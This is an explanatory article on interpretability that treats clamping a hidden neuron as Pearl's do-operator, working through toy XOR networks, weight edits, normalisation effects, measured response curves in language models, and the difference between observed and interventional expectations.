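# Clamping hidden neurons: the do-operator inside a feed-forward network

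## How can a feed-forward network be read as a causal model?

A feed-forward neural network turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through successive layers of small computing units called neurons. Neurons between the input and the output are called hidden neurons. Clamping a hidden neuron means holding its output at a chosen number while the rest of the network runs as usual. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained networks reach their answers, use clamping to find out what a neuron contributes. For example, they might hold its output at zero, run the network on some inputs, and check whether the predictions change.

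The reasoning behind the procedure comes from the statistics of cause and effect, which is usually used to study the effects of drugs or policies. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed its central notation, the do-operator, in the 1990s to represent forcing a variable to take a value. Applying it to a network requires first specifying the variables and which of them cause which, and this is easy for a feed-forward network.

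### Neurons, layers and the forward pass

A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The result is the neuron's activation on the given input. For example, suppose a ReLU neuron has weights 2 and −1 and bias −1. If the two neurons feeding it output 3 and 1, the total is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 and the activation is 4. If they output 0 and 1, the total is −2 and the activation is 0.

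Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, writes a whole layer as a single equation:

a(l) = σ(W a(l−1) + b)

Here a(l) is the list of activations in layer l, and a(0) is the input x. W is a matrix with one row of weights for each neuron in the layer, b is the list of biases, and σ is the nonlinear function, which acts on each entry separately. Each layer has its own W and b. The output layer often uses a different σ or none.

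The forward pass evaluates these equations in order, computing layer 1 from the input, layer 2 from layer 1, and so on to the output. Training finds good values for the weights and biases. These values don't change after training, so the forward pass is then a fixed function of x.

### What a structural causal model is

In a structural causal model, each endogenous variable has its own equation, which computes it from its direct causes. The model also has exogenous variables, whose values come from outside it.

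A structural equation has a direction: like a line of computer code, it assigns a value to the variable on the left. Pearl, in *Causal inference in statistics* (2009), gives the example y = βx + u, where x is the severity of a disease, y is the severity of a symptom, β is a constant and u stands for everything else that affects the symptom. The equation can be rearranged algebraically as x = (y − u)/β, but this does not mean that the symptom causes the disease. Pearl also requires the equations to be autonomous, which means that each one stays the same when someone changes another.

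The model's causal graph has an arrow from every direct cause to the variable it helps determine. If the arrows never form a loop, the model is acyclic and has exactly one solution for each setting of the outside variables. Makhija (2026), in *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator*, proves this by ordering the variables so that causes come before effects and evaluating them one at a time. The proof uses no probabilities, and its steps are the same as those of a forward pass.

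### The network as a causal model

In the causal model, the network's inputs are the exogenous variables, and its hidden neurons and outputs are the endogenous variables. Each neuron's equation is its row of the layer formula, with the weights, bias and nonlinear function filled in. Arrows run from the neurons in one layer to those in the next.

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, state as a proposition that every feed-forward network has a corresponding structural causal model. Their proof takes a few lines. Each neuron in a layer is a function of the neurons in the layer before, so those functions can serve as the causal equations, and the input neurons get their values from variables outside the network. They describe the interpretation as trivial, which seems right, since the proposition relabels the network and adds no information about it.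 But it lets researchers use definitions and theorems about causal models without checking each time whether they apply.

Sources differ slightly in how they treat the input. Chattopadhyay and colleagues want to intervene on the input neurons, so they place them inside the model and put separate noise variables behind them. Bleher treats the input as the outside variable, as do McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) in *The Hydra Effect*, a Google DeepMind study of a language model. This choice does not affect the hidden neurons.

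Causal models in medicine or economics usually attach a disturbance term to each equation, like the u in Pearl's example, to cover unmeasured influences. A hidden neuron's equation has no such term. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) explains that in a small feed-forward network, chance enters only when an input is drawn at random from a dataset, and that input then determines every activation and the output. Some networks, such as diffusion models, do use random numbers internally, but McGrath and colleagues note that these fit the same scheme if each source of noise is treated as an extra outside variable. The scheme also covers networks with connections that skip layers, such as the transformers behind language models, though their graphs have more arrows.

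When a network is read as a causal model, the variables are its activations, and the causes and effects are steps in its computation. McGrath and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming that networks form causal models of their training data. For example, the causal model of a network that predicts crime from ice-cream sales describes the network's arithmetic exactly, even if the network is wrong about crime.

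### The do-operator

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) use ice cream sales to explain intervention in *The Effects of Interventions*. Ice cream sales and violent crime rise together because both are higher in hot weather. If the authorities shut every ice-cream shop, sales no longer respond to temperature, so the arrow from temperature to sales disappears from the causal graph. The temperature still varies as before, and crime still varies with it.

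The do-operator is the general form of this move. Writing do(X = c) means deleting the equation for X, putting the constant c in its place, and leaving every other equation unchanged. Makhija gives a small numerical case with three variables in a chain:

```
A = u1
B = A + u2
C = 2·B
```

Here u1 and u2 come from outside the model. Under do(B = 7), the second line becomes B = 7 and the other two lines stay the same. The solution is A = u1, B = 7, C = 14. The change affects C, which depends on B, but not A.

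Textbooks sometimes describe the operation as cutting arrows and sometimes as replacing an equation. Makhija gives a computer-checked proof that both leave exactly the same dependencies among the variables. They are still not quite interchangeable, because the trimmed graph is the same for do(B = 7) and do(B = 0). The graph shows which variable was set, but only the equations show its value.

For a hidden neuron h the notation is do(h = c), and clamping is the act of carrying it out during a forward pass.

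### Why a network is an easy case

Much of the theory of causal inference exists because interventions are hard to perform. A researcher studying a drug doesn't know the true equations, can't measure everything that matters, and may have no ethical way to run the experiment. Much of Pearl's work therefore concerns when researchers can calculate the result of an intervention from observational data.

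An experimenter can intervene directly on a network. McGrath and colleagues call this almost the opposite of ordinary causal analysis, because the experimenter knows the model with complete certainty, down to each weight, can read every variable at once, and can perform long chains of interventions quickly. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) similarly contrast networks with weather, brains and economies, and conclude that claims about a network's structure can meet a very high standard of experimental testing.

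Another advantage of a network is that it satisfies an assumption Pearl, Glymour and Jewell mention in passing. The do-operator presumes that an intervention has no side effects, so that setting X affects later variables only through the value of X. This can fail in medicine. In their example, a patient forced to take a drug against religious objections may recover differently from one who simply received it. Overwriting a number in a computer's memory has no such side effects, because later neurons receive the new number and no information about how it was set.

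The results are still hard to interpret. A large network has an enormous number of parameters, and its variables, apart from the inputs and outputs, have no predefined meanings. Geiger and colleagues observe that in one obvious sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about such a model, but that knowing them is not the same as understanding it. It is also unclear whether the single neuron is the right unit to intervene on. McGrath and colleagues intervened on whole layers because they did not know how best to group the neurons, and they acknowledged that layers were probably too coarse.

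### Two networks that compute the same function

Two toy networks, small enough to check by hand, show how much the causal reading adds to a description of inputs and outputs. Both take two numbers, x1 and x2. Network A is:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
p  = ReLU(h1 − 2·h2)
output = p
```

Network B has one more hidden neuron, g, in the same layer as p:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
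p  = ReLU(h1 − 2·h2)
g  = ReLU(h1 − 2·h2 − 1)
output = p − 2·g
```

In terms of the layer formula, the first layer of each has the weight rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) and the biases 0 and −1. The output neuron applies no ReLU. If the inputs are binary, there are four cases:

| x1, x2 | h1 | h2 | p | g (B only) | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
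| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both networks compute "exclusive or", which means the output is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. The neuron h1 counts the inputs that are 1. The neuron h2 becomes active only when the count is two, and the weight of −2 then cancels the count.

The column for g contains only zeros, and this holds well beyond the four binary cases. Write s for x1 + x2, which can be any real number. The quantity h1 − 2·h2 then depends only on s:

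- If s is 0 or less, both neurons are silent and the quantity is 0.
- If s is between 0 and 1, h1 equals s and h2 is still 0, so the quantity is s.
- If s is 1 or more, it is s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s.

The value of h1 − 2·h2 rises to 1 at s = 1 and then falls. Because it never exceeds 1, h1 − 2·h2 − 1 is never positive, and g is zero for every real input. The output of B is then p − 2·0 = p, so networks A and B compute the same function.

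A and B differ as causal models. B has a variable, g, that A lacks, with its own equation, arrows into it from h1 and h2, and an arrow from it to the output. These arrows count under Makhija's definition even though g never does anything. By that definition, one variable depends on another if changing the second alone can change the value that the first one's equation returns. The test covers all combinations of values, including those that no input produces. The equation for g passes because it returns 0 at h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, and would return 2 at h1 = 3 and h2 = 0.

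Chattopadhyay and colleagues state, in a corollary to their proposition, that one can eliminate the hidden neurons by substituting each equation into the next until only inputs and outputs remain. Doing this to A and B gives the same function of x1 and x2. The two networks differ only in how they compute that function through their hidden neurons, and the substitution removes this information.

In general, models can agree on all the data and still disagree under intervention. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, prove that when the situations that would distinguish the models never occur in the data, collecting more data of the same kind does not help. They also trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits in which the colour of the ink tracked the size of the digit. The classifiers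 made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. When they edited a single digit in a picture, the classifiers' answers differed from those based on the digits' shapes in 26% of cases, as often as answers based on colour would have.

Those edits changed the input. Even edits of that kind could not distinguish Networks A and B, because the two networks give the same output for every input. An observer could tell them apart from the outside only by intervening on the hidden neurons.

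### Natural states

A natural state is a joint setting of the hidden activations that some input produces in the unaltered network. Bleher calls the set of all natural states the neural manifold. In a ReLU network, this set consists of flat pieces joined at creases.

For Networks A and B one can draw it. The first hidden layer depends on the input only through s, so its natural states are the points

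(h1, h2) = (max(s, 0), max(s − 1, 0))

as s runs over the real numbers. In the plane with h1 across and h2 up, this is a bent line. Every s of 0 or less gives the origin. As s goes from 0 to 1, the point moves along the horizontal axis to (1, 0), and from there it heads off diagonally, one step up for each step across. Adding p and g to the list of activations doesn't thicken the line, because h1 and h2 fix them both.

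Most points in the plane therefore never occur naturally. Some inputs give h1 = 1, and setting both inputs to 1 gives h2 = 1, but no input gives the pair (1, 1), because h1 = 1 forces s = 1 and hence h2 = 0. In larger networks too, n inputs can produce at most an n-dimensional set of natural states, however many hidden neurons there are.

A natural state can still be off-distribution, meaning outside the joint settings that the network's usual inputs produce. If the network receives only binary inputs, its first hidden layer has three possible states, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). The point (0.5, 0) is then off-distribution, but it is natural because x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0 would produce it.

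A and B agree on the bent line because no natural state activates the neuron g. This neuron is active wherever h1 − 2·h2 is greater than 1, a region that takes up a large part of the plane. One natural state, (1, 0), lies exactly on the region's edge.

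## What happens inside the network when a hidden neuron is clamped?

To clamp a hidden neuron, the experimenter runs the network as usual through the neuron's layer, replaces the neuron's activation with c, and computes every later layer from the resulting activations. An unaltered run on the same input provides the comparison.

On the input (1, 1), carrying out do(h2 = 0.5) in Network A gives:

```
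h1 = ReLU(1 + 1) = 2        (as before)
h2 = 0.5                    (was 1)
p  = ReLU(2 − 2·0.5) = 1    (was 0)
output = 1                  (was 0)
```

Clamping h2 leaves the input and h1 unchanged, because no arrow runs from h2 to either of them. In a deeper network, all the earlier layers would keep their values too. Only downstream neurons can change, and some may not. For example, a ReLU neuron whose total is negative both before and after the clamp outputs 0 each time.

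In a language model, activations can be earlier by position in the text as well as by layer. The model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes activations at every position. In the usual design, as McGrath and colleagues point out, activations at one position never depend on later positions, so a clamp at the tenth token doesn't change activations at the first nine. When the model generates text, each token it produces becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, so the input stays fixed only within a single pass. The clamp can then also affect later passes through the text the model has already written.

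An experimenter can clamp several neurons at once, and the clamps can interfere with each other. If every path from h to the output runs through other clamped neurons, changing h doesn't affect the output. If a second clamp blocks only some of the paths, it can reverse the first one's effect. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), a study of how language models choose between numbers, gives an example with two late blocks of neurons, in layers 34 and 35. Letting the layer 34 block run freely, instead of clamping it, raised the measured effect by 0.0106 nats (a unit for differences in log probability) when layer 35 also ran freely, but lowered it by 0.0118 nats when layer 35 was clamped. The differences are tiny and come from reconstructed readouts, not generated answers. Still, they make it hard to say that layer 34 supports or opposes the behaviour in general. Clamping a block also changes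 the input to everything after it, so the result doesn't isolate any single connection.

### The same clamp as an edit to the weights

An experimenter can get the result of a clamp without touching the forward pass, by changing the network's weights. The totals that enter the next layer are z = W a + b, where a is the list of activations in the clamped neuron's layer. Multiplying W by a means taking each column of W, multiplying it by one activation, and adding up the results. Write w_k for column k, which holds the weights on neuron k's outgoing connections. Then

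z = (sum of a_j w_j over all the other neurons j) + a_k w_k + b

Under do(h_k = c), the activation a_k is c on every input, so the terms a_k·w_k + b in the next layer's input become the constant c·w_k + b. We can therefore delete column k of that layer's weight matrix and replace the bias b with b + c·w_k. The edited network has one fewer neuron and gives the same output as the clamped network on every input.

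In Network A, do(h2 = 0.5) turns the equation for p into ReLU(h1 − 1). In Network B, h2 feeds both p and g with weight −2, so the same intervention lowers both biases by 1. If the clamped value c is 0, the biases don't change, and clamping the neuron is the same as deleting it.

The edit must cover every layer the neuron feeds, which may be several if the network has skip connections. It also requires c to be constant. In patching, c is the neuron's value on another input, so each new source input needs a new bias.

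A different edit sets all the neuron's incoming weights to zero and chooses its bias so that the nonlinear function returns c. This is the more literal version of do(h = c), since it removes the arrows into h and leaves the neuron in place with a constant equation. But it only works if the nonlinear function can output c. A ReLU neuron with no inputs outputs 3 if its bias is 3, but no bias makes it output −3. A tanh neuron with no inputs outputs 0.5 if its bias is about 0.55, but no bias makes it output 1.2, because tanh stays strictly between −1 and 1.

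The outgoing edit has no such limit, because the next layer multiplies and adds whatever number it receives. So do(h2 = −3) is well defined on Network A, even though no incoming weights and bias could make h2 output −3.

### Adding, scaling, cutting and deleting

Clamping is a hard intervention, meaning it replaces an equation with a constant. A soft intervention changes the equation but lets the neuron keep responding to its inputs. Asiaee gives the example of replacing what a group of neurons computes with an affine map (a weighted sum plus a constant). Experiments commonly use two simple soft interventions, adding a fixed amount to a neuron's activation and multiplying the activation by a fixed factor.

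On a single input these can be impossible to tell apart. If h2 is 1 and the experimenter wants 0.5, then clamping it to 0.5, halving it and subtracting 0.5 from it all send the same number to the next layer. They differ across inputs, as the outputs of Network A show:

| x1, x2 | Unaltered | h2 clamped to 0.5 | h2 halved | 0.5 subtracted from h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
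| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The clamp turns "exclusive or" into "and", since the output is now 1 only when both inputs are 1. Halving h2 instead turns "exclusive or" into "or". Halving has no effect on the first two rows because h2 is 0 there. For the same reason, scaling experiments can't show what a neuron would do if it became active on an input where it is normally 0.

Cutting an edge is more selective than clamping, because only one of the neurons that h feeds stops receiving its signal. In Network A, h2 has one outgoing edge, so cutting that edge is the same as clamping h2 to 0. In Network B, h2 has two outgoing edges. On the input (1, 1), cutting the edge from h2 to p changes the output from 0 to 2, and cutting the edge from h2 to g changes it to −2. Clamping h2 to 0 removes both signals, and the output stays at 0.

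Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, intervened on edges in image classifiers by multiplying the weights leaving a neuron by a factor β and holding all other weights fixed. Setting β to 0 removes the connections, and values between 0 and 1 weaken them. Multiplying all of a neuron's outgoing weights by β is the same as scaling its activation by β. They varied β between roughly 0.01 and 0.5 over 1,000 runs, and 98% to 100% of the neurons they had identified as important appeared in every run. This suggests that the choice of β has little influence on which neurons pass a significance test, though the size of the effects can still depend on it.

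### Where normalisation and recurrence matter

Clamping a neuron to zero is the same as deleting it in Networks A and B, but the two can differ in a transformer. Transformers repeatedly normalise their activations by dividing a whole list of numbers by a measure of its overall size. One common version, RMSNorm, divides by the root mean square, which is the square root of the average of the squared entries.

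If the list is (3, 4), its root mean square is about 3.54, so normalisation changes the first entry to 3/3.54 = 0.85. If the experimenter clamps the second entry to 0, the root mean square falls to 2.12 and later layers receive 1.41 for the first entry, although its raw value is still 3. If the experimenter deletes the second entry instead, the root mean square of the remaining list is 3 and the first entry becomes 1. The weight edit described above also no longer works with normalisation, because the later layer receives c divided by a number that varies with the input, and no constant bias can reproduce that.

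Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues note in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) that each component of a transformer affects almost every later one through this shared divisor. Researchers often avoid this complication by freezing the divisor at its value from the unaltered run. McGrath and colleagues did this in one of their measurements to make each layer's contribution to the output linear.

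Freezing the divisor can be a poor approximation. Baroni and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, by estimating the direct effect of each attention head. Attention heads move information between positions, and a head's direct effect is the part of its effect that reaches the output without passing through other components. The frozen estimates were off by 49% of the average size of the true effect. The researchers then gradually removed the normalisation while training the model a little further, and the error in the resulting model was zero. Researchers who report removing a component should therefore also state whether they recomputed the normalisation afterwards.

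The effect of clamping a neuron also depends on where the model normalises. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running list of numbers called the residual stream, and each neuron adds a multiple of its own fixed list, v. In most models, layers normalise what they read from the stream but not what they write to it. In that case, Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, treats setting a neuron's activation and adding a multiple of v to the stream as one operation, because both move the stream along the same line. Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models also normalise a layer's output before adding it. A very active neuron then increases the divisor applied to its own contribution, which limits its influence. Liu measured how closely the stream aligned with v, on a scale where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. In Gemma, setting a single neuron's activation to any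 value never raised the alignment above 0.19, although adding v directly to the stream could raise it further.

Recurrent networks feed their activations back into themselves at the next time step, which creates another difference between these interventions. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations of the fly nervous system and treats clamping a neuron's state, blocking its outgoing connections and deleting its state variable as three different interventions. In a single pass through a network like A or B, all three would give the same output if the clamped value were 0. In a recurrent network, the clamp has to hold at every time step. A neuron with blocked outgoing connections keeps receiving signals and updating its state, which matters if the experimenter records that state or later lifts the block.

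### The output as a function of the clamped value

If the input stays the same and the experimenter varies c, the output becomes a function f(c). The cheapest way to predict it is a first-order estimate. This takes the slope of the output with respect to the neuron at its natural value a, and multiplies it by the change:

f(c) ≈ f(a) + slope × (c − a)

One backward pass, the calculation normally used in training, gives this slope for every neuron at once. Clamping the neurons one by one would take a separate forward pass for each.

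The estimate is exact in a network with no nonlinear function. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a small linear network whose answer is "true" when its output is above 0. On the input (0, 1), one hidden neuron has the value −0.34 and the output is −1.2. The weight from that neuron to the output is 1, so raising the neuron's value by 1.68, to 1.34, also raises the output by 1.68, to 0.48, which changes the answer from "false" to "true".

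In a ReLU network, each later neuron either passes on its total or outputs 0. As long as none of them switches between the two, everything after the clamped neuron is a linear function of c, and the first-order estimate is exact. The slope can change when a later neuron crosses its threshold, so the graph of f is made of straight pieces joined at corners.

On the input (1, 1), h1 is 2, so under do(h2 = c) the two example networks compute:

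```
A: output = ReLU(2 − 2c)
B: output = ReLU(2 − 2c) − 2·ReLU(1 − 2c)
```

The natural value of h2 is 1, which happens to be exactly where p switches on. The slope is 0 if c increases from there and −2 if c decreases. The table uses −2, since the interesting clamps lower h2:

| c | First-order estimate | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (natural) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
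| −1 | 4 | 4 | −2 |

The estimate is correct for Network A at every value of c down to 0, but for Network B it is correct only down to c = 0.5, where g reaches its threshold. Below that point g is active and subtracts more than p adds, so the output falls again as c decreases. At c = 0 the output is back at its original value, so an experimenter who tried only c = 0 would record no effect.

The slope can also mislead in the other direction. Most software sets the slope of ReLU at exactly 0 to 0, so a backward pass on the input (1, 1) would predict that changing h2 has no effect in either network.

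### Extreme values

Once c is beyond the last threshold, f has no more corners, so the output of a ReLU network follows a straight line however extreme c becomes. Setting h2 to −100 on the input (1, 1) gives an output of 202 in Network A and −200 in Network B. The unaltered networks' outputs stay between 0 and 1 for every input.

If the later layers use tanh neurons, the output levels off instead as c grows. Suppose c passes through one tanh neuron and the output is 3·tanh(c). The output is 2.28 at c = 1, 2.89 at c = 2 and 3.00 at c = 10. Near c = 10 the slope is practically zero, so a first-order estimate made there would predict almost no change from lowering c to 0, although the output would fall by 3. The levelling off comes only from the later layers, because the clamp bypasses the clamped neuron's own nonlinear function.

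Normalisation has a similar effect in transformers. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) study steering, which means adding a multiple α of a list of numbers v to the residual stream. When v belongs to a single neuron, and Liu's equivalence holds in the model, this amounts to changing that neuron's activation, but v usually represents a concept and corresponds to many neurons. They prove that as α grows, the output approaches a limit that depends only on v, because the normalisation divides by an ever larger number and the prompt's contribution shrinks towards zero. In the limit, the model makes the same next-token prediction whatever text it has read.

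### Measured response curves in language models

Close to a neuron's natural value, the network's output often changes roughly in a straight line as the neuron's activation is shifted. In *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024) shifted the activations of randomly chosen neurons in seven language models by up to 10 in either direction, in steps of 0.2, and recorded the probability of the correct next token at each step. They counted a neuron as linear if shifts of up to 2 had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the changes in probability. By this standard, 92% to 97% of neurons were linear in six of the models, and 65% in the seventh, Qwen2.5-7B. The fit got worse with larger shifts and when they shifted more neurons together, which Zhao and colleagues explain as the pattern one would expect from a first-order estimate. A random neuron in a large model also has very little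 influence, and almost any smooth curve looks straight over a small enough stretch.

First-order estimates also predict the effects of steering fairly well. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares these estimates with the measured effects of 14 steering directions. The correlation was between 0.91 and 1.00 in each of six combinations of concept and model. The estimates predicted which directions would work best more accurately than how large the effects would be, and in two places they were too low.

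Over wider ranges the curves bend. Davies (2025), in *Flash Interpretability*, clamped single neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to values from −500 to 500. Davies had linked one neuron in layer 26 to dogs and tested it with the prompt "My favourite animal is". The probability of "dog" as the next token was zero at strongly negative values and over 0.9 at strongly positive ones. A neuron for California, in the last of the 32 layers, gave a steeper, S-shaped curve for the prompt "I live in", but there negative values raised the probability of "California" to almost 1. The sign can reverse because Llama multiplies these activations by a second, gating value and then by the outgoing weights, and either of these can be negative.

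Davies suggests that the second curve is S-shaped because the neuron is in the final layer, and the arithmetic supports this. A language model gives each possible next token a score and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total. Ignoring the final normalisation, a neuron in the last layer adds c·m to a token's score, where m is a fixed number for each token. As c changes, the logarithm of a token's probability then rises at the rate

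m − (average of m over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities)

Raising c shifts probability towards tokens with a large m, so the probability-weighted average of m goes up. The token with the largest m stays above this average, and its probability rises along an S-shaped curve. The probability of a token with a fairly large m rises at first, then falls once the average exceeds that token's m.

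Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved a result of this kind for steering in a simplified model and found the same rise and fall in eleven real language models. They also steered towards concepts such as joy, sampled 32 continuations for each of 12 prompts, and had another language model judge whether the concept was present. The concept's frequency followed a simpler pattern, mostly an S-shaped curve. The exceptions included cases where the most likely next token had become a punctuation mark and the text degenerated. Steering in either direction also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. The damage grew roughly with the square of α at first and then levelled off.

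An S-shaped curve can also come from the way researchers measure the output. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) reports a sweep of the steering strength from 0 to 1 in ten steps. The response was the output of a probe, a small classifier that reads the final layer's activations. A two-parameter logistic curve, which is S-shaped, fitted this response almost perfectly, with a median R² of 0.99999 over 468 fits. Probes of this type usually end in a logistic function. If this one did, the fit mainly shows that the probe's score before that function changed linearly with the steering strength.

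Other responses are flat at first and then change suddenly. Liu studied a neuron in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B using simple addition problems. At low doses the model kept adding. When the neuron's contribution reached about a third of the size of the residual stream, the model switched to multiplying, and at about 1.5 times the stream's size its output collapsed. The gradient at the neuron's natural value did not predict these changes. It was indistinguishable from noise and ranked last among 61 neurons.

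Scaling experiments have also had mixed results. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) selected fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in each of six language models because their activity predicted false answers. They multiplied these neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and measured how often the models went along with false premises, misleading context, mistaken corrections and harmful requests. Compliance generally rose with the factor, by about 3.0 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. Some of the curves dipped at intermediate factors, which the researchers tentatively attribute to activations that had moved off-distribution.

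*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports the same kind of scaling on three models, with the rate of false answers as the outcome. Setting the selected neurons to zero changed that rate by only 0.0019, which was not statistically significant. The two results are compatible, since a neuron can affect how readily a model goes along with a user without affecting how often it gets facts wrong. They show that a response curve depends on the outcome measured as well as on the neuron.

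The shape of the response also varies between models. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) scaled attention heads in eight models. In four of them, setting the heads to zero reduced the measured effect by 12% to 23%, and scaling them by 2 or 3 increased it by 5% to 11%. In two others, the effect levelled off slightly at high factors. In both versions of Llama, it dropped substantially at a factor of 3, in one case to below its normal level.

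Clamping a neuron to 0 can be too weak an intervention. In *Language Arithmetics* (2025), researchers tried to switch off neurons associated with particular languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, clamping them to 0 did not have the required effect, but clamping them to −1 did. In Mistral-Nemo, the researchers had to use −2.5 because nothing between 0 and −2 was enough.

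## How does clamping a neuron differ from observing it, and how is the effect measured?

A researcher can observe a neuron by recording its activation on many inputs and comparing the outputs that occur with high and low values. This usually gives a different answer from clamping the neuron, even if the network is tiny and the researcher has seen every input.

### Seeing and setting

Suppose Network A receives the four binary inputs equally often. In the unaltered network, h2 is 0 on three of them. The outputs for those three inputs are 0, 1 and 1, with a mean of 2/3. On the remaining input, (1, 1), h2 is 1 and the output is 0. The observed difference is therefore −2/3.

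A clamping experiment runs all four inputs at both values of h2:

| x1, x2 | Unaltered output | h2 clamped to 0 | h2 clamped to 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Mean | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The effect of moving h2 from 0 to 1 is −1, not −2/3.

E[y | h2 = 0] is the mean output over the inputs on which h2 happens to be 0, which is 2/3 for Network A. The interventional expectation, E[y | do(h2 = 0)], is the mean output over all inputs with h2 clamped to 0, which is 1. Network A outputs h1 whenever h2 is 0, so both values are means of h1, but over different inputs. The first excludes (1, 1), the only input with h1 = 2, because h2 is not 0 there. The second includes it, since clamping sets h2 to 0 on every input.

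Neurons in the same layer receive the same inputs, so the value of one is evidence about the others. The input is a common cause, like hot weather, which raises both ice cream sales and crime. For example, a neuron with the same incoming weights and bias as h2 but no outgoing connections would also have an observed difference of −2/3, although clamping it would not affect the output.

Statisticians deal with this problem by comparing cases that are alike in other respects. As Chattopadhyay and colleagues point out, a regression gives the interventional expectation only if it controls for every variable that creates a spurious link. For h2, that means comparing inputs that have the same h1 but different values of h2. No two of the four inputs meet this condition, so the comparison is impossible here.

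Network B shows that the effect of clamping h2 can't be determined from recordings of h1, h2 and the output. These values are the same as Network A's on every input, so the observed difference is again −2/3. But clamping h2 to 0 in Network B gives the outputs 0, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 1/2, and clamping it to 1 gives 0 on every input. The effect is −1/2, half of what it is in Network A.

### Effects on one input and on average

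For a single input, the individual causal effect of a clamp is the output with the clamp minus the output without it. For do(h2 = 0) in Network A, the effect is 2 on the input (1, 1) and 0 on the other three inputs. It can be computed exactly with two forward passes, one with the clamp and one without.

The average causal effect is a difference between means over many inputs. If a variable has only two values, the textbook definition is E[y | do(h = 1)] − E[y | do(h = 0)]. Activations can take many values, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues use a more general formula:

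ACE(c) = E[y | do(h = c)] − baseline

The effect of a clamp then depends on the baseline. For h2 in Network A, three reasonable choices give:

| Baseline | Mean output at baseline | Effect of do(h2 = 0) | Effect of do(h2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered network | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| h2 clamped to 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average over clamps from 0 to 1 | 0.375 | 0.625 | −0.375 |

The difference between the two effects is −1 in every row, so comparisons between two clamps don't depend on the baseline, although the effect of a single clamp does.

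Chattopadhyay and colleagues chose the averaged baseline and assume that the experimenter is equally likely to pick any value in the neuron's range, unless there is a reason to assume otherwise. They avoided a fixed reference such as zero because earlier work had found that it makes attributions sensitive to how the inputs are scaled and shifted. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) instead subtracts the mean output under one chosen reference intervention.

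An older proposal, *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* (2018), compares each intervention with no intervention and averages the effects over the variable's values, weighted by each value's probability. For h2 this gives 3/4 × 0.5 + 1/4 × (−0.5) = 0.25. The two effects have opposite signs and partly cancel, so the average is a poor guide to how much h2 matters.

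### A shortcut, and what changes for hidden neurons

The direct way to compute an interventional expectation is to run every input once for each value of c. Chattopadhyay and colleagues save most of this work with a second-order Taylor expansion, which approximates the network near its average input by a quadratic function:

E[y | do(x_i = c)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ · Σ f_jk(μ) · Cov(x_j, x_k)

Here f is the output as a function of the inputs, and μ is the vector of input means, with c in place of the mean of x_i. The sum runs over all pairs of inputs, f_jk is the second derivative of f with respect to the pair, and Cov is their covariance, which is 0 for any pair that includes the clamped neuron. The first-order term is zero because deviations from a mean average to zero.

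For example, suppose f = x1·x2², x1 is clamped to 3, and x2 is 0 or 2 with equal probability. The mean and variance of x2 are both 1, so f(μ) is 3. The second derivative with respect to x2 is 2 × 3 = 6, so the correction is ½ × 6 × 1 = 3. The estimate is 3 + 3 = 6, which equals the true mean of the two outputs, 0 and 12.

On a digit classifier with four hidden layers, a version of the calculation that avoids computing all the second derivatives took 0.04 seconds per estimate, while the exact calculation took 3.04 seconds. The researchers then fitted a polynomial to the estimates for different values of c and used it to calculate the baseline and any further values.

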